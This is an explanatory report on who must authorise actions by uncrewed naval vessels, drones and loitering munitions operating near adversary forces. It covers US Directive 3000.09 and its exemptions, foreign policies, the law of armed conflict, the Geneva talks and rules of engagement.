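# Human authorisation for autonomous weapons and sensors operating near adversary forces

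## What has to be authorised when an unmanned system operates near an adversary?

Authorisation is a decision by a named person, acting within their authority, to permit a specific action or a bounded class of actions. For example, a ship's captain may authorise a gun crew to fire a warning shot, and a president may authorise a strike. Armed forces have long had rules about who may permit what, but these became harder to apply once navies and air forces began sending unmanned vessels, aircraft and underwater vehicles close to the forces of states with which they are not at war. Nobody is aboard to judge what a foreign warship is doing, and the people who could judge may be hundreds of miles away, relying on an unreliable radio link. Someone therefore has to decide which actions the system may take by itself, which need a person's approval, how senior that person must be, and whether the approval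 comes before or during the mission.

### The systems

Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) range from speedboats to small ships. The US Navy's first medium-sized ones, Sea Hunter and Seahawk, are each nearly 135 feet long. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, described them as surveillance vessels that send data to crewed ships and help them hunt submarines. Other USVs are meant to carry missiles. The Navy plans to use large USVs partly as floating magazines to supplement crewed ships' weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). One test vessel, Ranger, fired an SM-6 missile in 2021.

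Radio barely reaches uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), so they spend much of a mission out of contact with any controller. The largest American one, Boeing's Orca, is 85 feet long, sails directly from a pier and can lay mines covertly, according to ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026). Long-endurance aerial drones such as the Navy's MQ-4C Triton watch wide areas of sea from high altitude. A loitering munition combines features of a drone and a missile. It flies to an area, searches for a target, and destroys itself when it attacks. The Israeli Harpy has done this against radar transmitters since the early 1990s.

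The oldest of these machines in regular service are mounted on crewed ships. One is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles. An operator can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles arrive for people to handle. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

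Autonomy means something different for each type of system. For a medium USV, it has so far mostly meant navigation, which includes holding a course, avoiding collisions and steering around areas the operator has marked as closed. Sea Hunter's maker says the vessel covered more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego this way in 2026 (ExecutiveBiz, *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, 2026). For a UUV, autonomy also covers what the vehicle does during long periods out of contact. A surveillance drone may fly a route and sort what its sensors pick up. A loitering munition may pick its own target, and a Phalanx in automatic mode runs the whole sequence from detection to firing, though only against objects flying at the ship.

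Whether a vessel is autonomous is a separate question from whether its weapons are. An unmanned surface vessel can cross an ocean unaided while carrying missiles that only a person can launch, and a destroyer with 300 people aboard can carry a gun that fires by itself. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

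### In, on and out of the loop

Human involvement is usually described in terms of a decision loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it within the time available, called the veto window. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, roughly matches the first arrangement to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

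The match is rough because the loop belongs to a particular action at a particular moment, and one machine can pass through all three arrangements in an afternoon. Take a radar-homing missile of the kind Horowitz described. A pilot picks out a radar and presses the button, which puts a human firmly in the loop for the launch. Nobody supervises the missile afterwards, and if the radar turns out to stand on the roof of a school, nobody can call it back. The Pentagon still counts fire-and-forget weapons of this type as semi-autonomous, since a person chose the target. CNAS, in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), puts the difference in terms of order: with a semi-autonomous weapon the human chooses the target and then activates the weapon, whereas with an autonomous one the human activates the weapon and the weapon then selects. (CNAS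 is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

The operator's role depends on orders as much as on engineering. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort once the drone has found a possible target, which puts the human in the loop. A commander could change the operator's role without altering the hardware. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that describes future systems in which AI will start an action while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

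Even when no human is in the loop at the moment of impact, one usually was earlier, because whoever launched the weapon accepted a range of things it might later do. This is advance authorisation, which means approving, before a mission, actions the system may later take within stated limits without further approval. The practical argument is mostly about how wide those limits should be and who may set them.

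### The decisions in a mission

The military detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain, runs from finding a target to hitting it. A mission near an adversary involves more decisions than this sequence covers, and most of them come long before anyone considers firing.

Four levels of command share these decisions. The operator handles one or more systems from a console. The unit commander is the captain of the controlling ship or the head of a USV unit; the US Navy announced three new USV divisions in January 2026. The theatre commander, such as the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, directs all forces in a region, often through a group admiral. Political leaders are at the top, which in the United States means the president and the secretary of defence.

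It is hard to tell from public documents which level of authority makes which decision. As Horowitz pointed out, the US directive on autonomy in weapons covers how the Pentagon develops and fields them. Separate rules on the use of force govern decisions during a mission, and states keep the detailed orders for an operation largely secret. The table shows the general pattern in naval practice, but the rules of engagement for a particular operation can assign any decision in it to a higher or lower level.

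| Decision | What it permits | Who typically holds the authority | Can the effect be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying | Sending the system to the area with a given payload | Theatre commander; political leader if the place or the weapon is sensitive | Yes, by recall |
| Approaching | Closing to a stated distance from foreign forces | Unit commander, within the theatre commander's limits | Yes, short of a collision |
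| Switching on an active sensor | Sending out radar or sonar pulses | Unit commander, under a standing plan for emissions | Only in part: the adversary keeps its recordings |
| Passing on target data | Sending positions precise enough to aim a weapon | Unit or theatre commander; political leader if another state receives them | No, once the recipient has acted |
| Warning | Radio calls, lights and sound signals; in some cases warning shots | Operator for signals; unit commander or higher for shots | Signals yes; shots hardly |
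| Jamming | Blocking radio, radar or satellite navigation | Theatre commander; unit commander in self-defence | The jamming stops at once; an accident it causes does not |
| Firing | Using a weapon against a vessel, aircraft or person | Unit commander in self-defence; otherwise theatre commander or political leader | No |
| Continuing after circumstances change | Relying on an approval whose assumptions no longer hold | Whoever gave the approval | Depends on the action |
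| Aborting | Stopping an action or withdrawing | Operator, usually without asking | Usually, though the opportunity may be gone |

Broadly, the harder an action is to reverse, the more senior the person who must authorise it. A junior officer may turn a vessel around, but only someone senior may order an irreversible action, meaning one whose main effects cannot be undone. Irreversible actions include lethal strikes and the disclosure of a secret capability, so a radar pulse that is harmless in itself can need approval if it would reveal such a capability. Although firing is the least reversible action in the table, a captain under attack may order it in self-defence without asking anyone, because an answer from above would come too late. Much of the difficulty with uncrewed systems comes from this exception, because captains were given that freedom on the assumption that they are on the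 spot and have a crew to protect.

Passing on target data deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. An unarmed USV can supply the target position for a missile fired from another ship, and the person who approves the transmission may know little about the shot that follows. The US directive, the best-known policy on the subject, does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it can exclude a vessel that is part of a kill chain.

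The decision to continue a mission is the most easily missed, because the mission continues unless someone intervenes. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The Pentagon's definitions leave open whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one or whether the approval lapsed when the formation broke up. A group of warships can also split up, or mingle with merchant ships.

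The US military faced an earlier version of this problem with LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon for finding mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles out and search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of approved targets. CNAS reports that the tests succeeded, but defence leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high, especially in wider or longer searches. A data link would have let an operator reconsider, but it would have added cost and a new weakness for an enemy to exploit. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) now requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or obtain further operator input.

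Aborting a mission is easy while the operator has a working link to the vessel. If the link fails, the operator still has the authority to stop the mission but cannot use it, and the vessel follows its lost-link behaviour, which is whatever its programmers specified for when it cannot reach its controllers. Losing the controlling ship also raises the question of who inherits the authority, which the trade publication Shephard discussed in November 2026 in *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

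### Peacetime and crisis compared with open war

In open war an enemy warship is a lawful target because of what it is, so the attacker's problem is to identify it correctly. During a crisis everyone may already know which frigate it is, and it has every right to be there, so the decision depends on what it is about to do. A sharp turn towards a USV might be a drill, intimidation, poor seamanship or the start of an attack, and these look much alike for the first few minutes.

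This weakens the safeguards that made earlier autonomous weapons acceptable. CNAS describes how designers restricted each weapon to certain classes of target, stored in a library, and limited the area and duration of its search. These safeguards work well for identifying targets but don't help with judging intent, because a destroyer's radar signature doesn't reveal whether it is bluffing. CNAS limited its own proposed principles to armed conflict, where it considered the legal and moral questions most acute, so they don't cover peacetime, when vessels usually shadow each other.

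Civilian traffic raises the risk of a mistaken attack. The Cold War CAPTOR mine, which waited on a deep seabed and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine, carried little of that risk. It ignored surface ships, civilians do not travel in the deep sea, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields lay. On the surface of the South China Sea or the Persian Gulf, freighters, tankers and fishing boats pass constantly, and some of the fishing boats work for a state. The airspace above is just as busy. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, facing Iranian gunboats near a commercial airway, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. CNAS attributes the mistake to the overload on the ship's commanders and suggests that better automation for combining sensor data might have prevented it, which is a reasonable conjecture. The case shows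 that having a human on the spot make the decision is not always enough to prevent such a mistake.

A mistaken shot in a crisis, unlike one in wartime, may start a conflict, and the government that has to deal with the consequences may learn of it from the other side. The Congressional Research Service lists the implications of large USVs for "miscalculation or escalation at sea" among the issues for Congress. The risk of escalation is the main reason political leaders involve themselves further down the chain of command in a crisis than in a war, and keep decisions that a captain would otherwise make.

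### The carrier group deployment of October 2026

The US Navy now faces this question in practice. On 14 October 2026 Hung Cao, the acting secretary of the Navy, told an audience in Washington that the carrier strike group of the USS Theodore Roosevelt had deployed with a large uncrewed surface vessel, the first strike group to do so. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), a Bloomberg report, identified the vessel as Seahawk, citing a person familiar with it. It reported that the group was heading to the Middle East to give commanders more options if President Trump chose to resume strikes on Iran. Sources disagree on when the deployment began. The Straits Times says the carrier left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* says it left on 8 October.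 Leidos, which makes Seahawk, had already announced the deployment on 8 September.

Whether Seahawk carries weapons is unclear. It was delivered unarmed in 2021, fitted mainly for surveillance and tracking submarines, and the Navy has not released its present configuration. OKdiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026) notes that Leidos does not claim it is armed. Cao commented, "Imagine having more guns out there", which could describe the ship as it is or only an ambition. If Seahawk is unarmed, there is no decision to fire, but decisions about approaching, sensing and passing on target data remain.

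The US Navy expects to have over 30 medium unmanned surface vessels in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, up from about four now, along with thousands of small ones (Stassis, 2026, *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific*). The command arrangements are changing too. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and two months later Vincent (2026) reported on guidance meant to speed up its creation, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

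### An armed vessel 200 nautical miles out

A single invented case makes the decisions easier to compare. An armed USV about the size of Seahawk is following an adversary's warships. The two states are in a crisis. Both have put forces on alert and say publicly that they want to avoid war, and neither has fired. The USV carries a radar, cameras, receivers that pick up other ships' transmissions, and missiles in a container on its deck. Its orders are to stay with the warships and report where they go.

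The controlling ship is 200 nautical miles away and would need almost seven hours to arrive at 30 knots. Direct radio between two ships' masts reaches only a few tens of miles, so every picture and command travels by satellite or relay aircraft, and the adversary can try to jam both. Merchant ships and fishing boats cross the area all day. The warships' crews can see the container on the USV's deck, but they cannot tell what is in it or whether anyone is watching them through the cameras.

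## What human involvement do current policies and international law require?

No treaty or public US policy requires a person to approve each shot from an autonomous vessel. US policy requires designers to allow for human judgement but does not specify when anyone must exercise it. The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and governments disagree about whether a single decision made before the weapon has detected anything can satisfy those duties.

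### Human judgement in Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is an internal policy that binds the armed forces, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. It mainly requires that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop", and judgement is a looser requirement than approval. Suppose a commander checks the traffic in an area, decides that only warships are likely to be there, and releases a loitering munition for 20 minutes. The commander has exercised judgement, even though nobody will approve the target the munition selects. American diplomats have defended the directive's vagueness by arguing that the right amount of judgement varies by weapon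 and setting.

The limits on time and area are just as open, since they depend on what the commander and operator intended, and the directive sets no maximum in minutes or miles. The duty to stop or get further operator input has a more definite effect, because a weapon that has lost contact cannot get that input and must stop.

Designers must also minimise failures, which under the directive include the effects of jamming, decoys and poor communications as well as broken parts and bad software. According to the glossary, minimising means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. The directive leaves the officials who review the weapon to decide what level is acceptable.

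A weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator has selected only a "specific target group", which can be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels but not a type of vessel. An operator could therefore assign the USV's missiles to the flotilla it is following and let them select among the ships, and the missiles would still be semi-autonomous. They would be autonomous if the operator set them to attack any frigate of a certain class. The distinction gets harder to apply if the flotilla scatters, as the tank formation did before the drone swarm arrived.

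### The senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary of defence for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

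Reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole process in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

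The officials approve types of weapon but do not approve missions. For missions, the directive requires only that the people who authorise or operate the weapon take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Four kinds of weapon escape the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
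- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some jammers.

The exemption for uncrewed vessels matters most here, and it is broader than the one for crewed ships. A supervised gun on a destroyer is exempt from senior review only if it is for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The clause on uncrewed vessels covers supervised weapons used "for defending" them, whatever the type of attack. Read literally, it would let the Pentagon field a gun on the USV without senior review even if the gun could engage a slow drone that had been circling for an hour. The drafters may not have intended the difference, but a programme office under pressure to deliver could rely on it.

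Restricting the exemption to materiel does not clearly protect people, because a patrol boat approaching the USV is equipment with a crew on board. The 2012 edition of the directive expressly excluded "selecting humans as targets" from its exemption for supervised defensive weapons. The current text refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary for the meaning of materiel and does not explain how to treat a crewed target. A cautious lawyer would send a weapon that could attack crewed boats for review. The exemption covers only the review, so exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements and the rule on human judgement.

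The directive forbids the heads of regional commands to use or modify a weapon in a way that would have needed the senior review unless they get that approval. This restriction is important because Just Security reported in July 2026 that some weapons in service can run fully autonomously but are used as semi-autonomous ones, with an operator in the loop, only because policy requires it.

### Lost communications and unarmed vessels

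Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first edition of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under a clause in that edition, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications could not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition does not include this clause, although summaries of the policy sometimes cite it as if it were still in force.

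Losing the old clause may make little practical difference, because a weapon that starts picking its own targets when its link fails can select and engage them without an operator, so it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review. But the old clause prohibited that design, while the present text allows it if a committee approves.

The directive also does not state whether a gun defending an uncrewed vessel under the exemption must stop firing when communications are lost. An operator-supervised weapon is designed so that operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the adversary jams the link to the USV, the design is unchanged but nobody can intervene. The directive's general requirements to minimise the consequences of failures and keep to the operator's intentions suggest that the gun should stop firing.

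The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition has only "operator", but the meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so none of these provisions applies to Seahawk if it carries no weapons. Other rules cover the approval of reconnaissance. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and mines, including mines laid by an underwater vehicle, even though a mine waits for its target with nobody supervising it.

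### Has the Pentagon replaced the directive?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its January 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July. No new edition appears to have come out since the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have changed its policy without announcing it. The memorandum also promised a classified annex.

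Some in Congress worried about a quick rewrite. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

The public part of the memorandum contains no rule on human approval of attacks. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a supervisor and a working stop button would meet that definition. The memorandum also holds commanders at every level responsible for lawful use, and directs agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on.

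That last instruction followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon acted against the company in February and March 2026 after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic objected that current models are not reliable enough for this use. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the Pentagon is not publicly known to run any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon, so the argument was about future use. But the dispute established that the government will not accept a supplier's rule on human involvement in place of its own.

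### Is a human always in the loop?

The targeting doctrine of April 2026, as quoted by NDTV, calls present systems "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates the action. It contrasts them with future systems, in which AI acts first and people monitor it. The doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and makes commanders responsible for the effects of whatever tools they use. The Pentagon has not released the document, so these quotations are most of what outsiders know of it.

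A Pentagon official promised that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is a forecast and the official was describing current practice. The memorandum is consistent with both, since it requires only that someone can monitor and correct the system. The official's claim is harder to reconcile with the directive, which lets the Pentagon field weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, as a Phalanx does in automatic mode. One could reply that shooting down a missile is not a "critical operational decision", or that "AI" does not include a radar-guided gun designed in the 1970s. Both replies are defensible, but either one means the official promised much less than "always" suggests.

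The official's reply is also not binding. It would no longer be true if the armed forces adopted the AI-initiated systems that the doctrine foresees, yet those systems could still comply with the directive if its reviewers judged monitoring to be an appropriate level of human judgement. The directive rules out very little, but it is a better guide than the reply to what the United States has ruled out.

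The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Even so, three "don't know" answers are a poor sign for a policy that relies on people monitoring AI after it has started an action. The office that teaches the responsible AI principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

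Outsiders have even less information about the senior reviews, so they cannot tell whether the reviewing committee is strict or lenient. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was already disclosing little about them in the year of the new directive.

Congress may tighten the rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, including software that draws up target lists but doesn't fire weapons. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said this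 would be a "big change". Congress had not passed the bill by 17 November 2026, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

### British, French, Chinese and Russian policy

Britain's position is close to the American one, though worded differently. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this can mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand, so a British commander could lawfully rely on advance authorisation. The government also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. The value of that assurance depends on what "fully autonomous" means, and a House of Lords committee criticised the government in 2023 for having no working definition.

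France's policy explicitly depends on how it defines full autonomy. In 2021, its defence ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and escape the chain of command, from partially autonomous ones, which can take some decisions within limits that commanders set. France renounced fully autonomous weapons and kept partially autonomous ones as an option. It gave up little, because few armed forces would want a weapon that changes its own rules of operation.

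In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China said it was concerned about weapons that are lethal, act without human control throughout the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Almost no plausible weapon has all five characteristics. For example, a missile that its operators could switch off would not qualify. In 2022 China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control but may be highly autonomous. China can therefore support a ban in principle without giving up anything its armed forces are likely to build.

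Russia accepts that humans should keep control of weapons but insists that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It regards existing law as sufficient and has consistently opposed a new treaty.

None of the four has published a rule requiring a person to approve every engagement. Their stated policies differ mainly in the terms used for the weapons they renounce, and all four would probably permit a supervised defensive gun on the armed USV. The more important differences may be in unpublished orders and in what each navy trusts its captains to do.

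### What the law of armed conflict demands

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, governs how states fight once a conflict exists. The main written rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles as customary law, which binds every state.

Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that reduce civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

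Distinction can be easier at sea than on land, because a warship is a military objective by its nature and has a recognisable shape and radar signature. Fishing boats are harder to classify. According to the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, small coastal fishing vessels are exempt from attack while they only fish, but one that starts reporting the positions of warships can lose that protection. Hull recognition cannot establish whether a boat has lost its protection, because the boat looks the same either way.

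These rules do not mention autonomous weapons or expressly require a human decision for each attack. Those who think the law requires one anyway point to the judgements an attack involves. Proportionality means weighing lives against military advantage, which are unlike things, and the answer can change within minutes if a ferry comes into range. The duty to call off an attack also seems to presuppose that someone is watching, because otherwise it could not "become apparent" to anyone that the target is a trawler. On this view, a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will strike, or when, has not made the decision the law requires.

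The United States holds, in the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, that the rules bind people and not weapons. The person who launches a missile must therefore assess proportionality, using what they know about the weapon and the area, and can do so in advance if the weapon behaves predictably. Armed forces have always relied on advance judgements to some extent, since an artillery shell can't be recalled and the situation may change before a long-range torpedo arrives.

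How much human judgement the law requires depends largely on what counts as one attack. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and gives no maximum size or duration. If sending a weapon to search an area for an hour is a single attack, one human decision covers everything it does. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must have been able to judge each of them beforehand. The American argument is sound for a weapon that searches an empty patch of ocean for ten minutes, because the commander's picture will still be roughly true at the end, but it is weak for one that searches a shipping lane for six hours. The directive and most proposals for a treaty therefore include limits on time, area and type of target, which keep the facts close to what the commander assumed.

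All of this applies only in armed conflict, but the armed USV's mission takes place in a crisis. Outside armed conflict, the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. To justify firing on a foreign frigate, the state operating the USV would need to cite a hostile act or hostile intent. The law of armed conflict would begin to apply with the first exchange of fire, after the most important decision, whether to open fire, had already been made.

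### "Meaningful human control" and the Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British campaign group. It appealed to states that wanted a treaty because it set a minimum level of human involvement without requiring a person to steer every missile. The word "meaningful" excludes an operator who presses a button when prompted without knowing what the target is. The United States has resisted the phrase. Its diplomats argue that what matters is whether the weapon carries out the commander's intention, and that more automation sometimes achieves this better than more manual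 control, as when a missile's seeker corrects a poor aim. The directive uses the word "judgment", which can be complete before launch, whereas "control" suggests human involvement that continues afterwards.

In 2019, states endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. In 2023, states instructed a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. This work led to the elements of September 2026.

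The group's 2025 drafts described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. They called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' preferred term, "control". They also listed ways to achieve this, such as limiting the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of force. A commander could satisfy most of these measures before the mission, so even this compromise wording would not have required a person to approve each engagement.

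At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that it fell short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

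The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It pointed out that 163 states had called for such negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

Anews did not name the states that prevented a stronger mandate, but earlier votes and statements suggest which states were resistant. Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025, arguing that existing law is enough. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but opposed the one in 2025, and it has long preferred non-binding commitments to a treaty. India voted against the 2023 resolution, partly because it thought that talks in New York would duplicate those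 in Geneva. States with advanced weapons programmes also have reason to be cautious about a treaty, because it would restrict weapons that they expect to have and that a rival might build in secret.

Two more years of talks could still produce a binding protocol, and Nakamitsu insisted that this remained possible. But the convention applies to armed conflict. Unless states gave the protocol a wider scope, it could govern how they design an armed USV and use it in war, while what the USV may do when it meets a foreign frigate in peacetime could still depend on each state's own orders.

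## How do rules of engagement decide when a machine may use force?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are a state's orders to its forces on when, where, against whom and how they may use force. They also cover actions short of shooting, such as how close a ship may go to a foreign one. ROE are written for officers, so a navy that wants an uncrewed vessel to follow them must either have a person apply them remotely or turn them into software. Some rules can be converted to software much more faithfully than others.

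### How commanders make the rules and pass them down

States classify the rules of engagement for most real operations, but two public documents show how the system works. One is the US Standing Rules of Engagement of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released, with many passages blacked out, after a freedom of information request. The other is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* by Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), a set of numbered rules that any country can choose from for training or operations. The US Naval War College has published a similar guide, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*.

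In the American system, the secretary of defence approves the standing rules, which apply to all operations outside US territory. Commanders then adapt them to a mission with numbered permissions and limits called "supplemental measures". Measures 001 to 099 need the secretary's approval, and the next hundred need approval from the head of a regional command. More junior commanders may use the rest unless someone above them has withheld a measure. Commanders send requests up the chain of command and receive authorisations back in numbered messages. Commanders at any level may tighten the rules but not loosen them, and they must tell the secretary if they tighten a rule that the secretary approved.

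The released text includes sample messages about an invented border conflict between two American allies, Purple and Yellow. Under an early message, US forces must stay neutral and keep at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. A later message lifts that limit and requires them to watch the ships of a third country, Orange, and to discourage any attempt to escalate, by all means short of armed force. A USV could obey the 50-mile limit with a satellite receiver and a chart, but a programmer could derive almost no specific instructions from "discourage any attempt to escalate".

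The two documents also differ on actions the rules do not mention. The American rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted or reserved for higher approval. Cole and colleagues say a commander must assume there is no authority for an unmentioned action beyond self-defence. Software needs a default too, and the restrictive one is safer because no programmer can list every situation in advance. But an American USV programmed that way would operate under tighter rules than the destroyer controlling it.

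The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* tells military lawyers to learn what weapons can and cannot do, and says that lawyers and operators must "speak the same language". The engineers who write a machine's software have to share that language too.

### Self-defence and declared enemies

A unit may have permission to fire because of what the other side is doing or because of who the other side is.

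Under the American rules, self-defence depends on the other side's conduct. A unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and needs nobody's permission. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated persons or property. It also includes force used directly to obstruct the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of either kind. Under the rules, "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Commanders at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time. They should give a warning and a chance to withdraw if time allows, and may use no more force than they need to deal decisively with the threat.

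Under status-based rules, American units may attack a force that the appropriate authority has declared hostile, even if it has done nothing threatening. The difficulty is then positive identification, which means reasonable certainty, to the standard the ROE set, that an object is a legitimate target. For an unknown aircraft, the standing rules mention visual recognition, radio contact, comparison with flight plans, electronic interrogation and analysis of its track. A machine can do much of this, often faster than a person.

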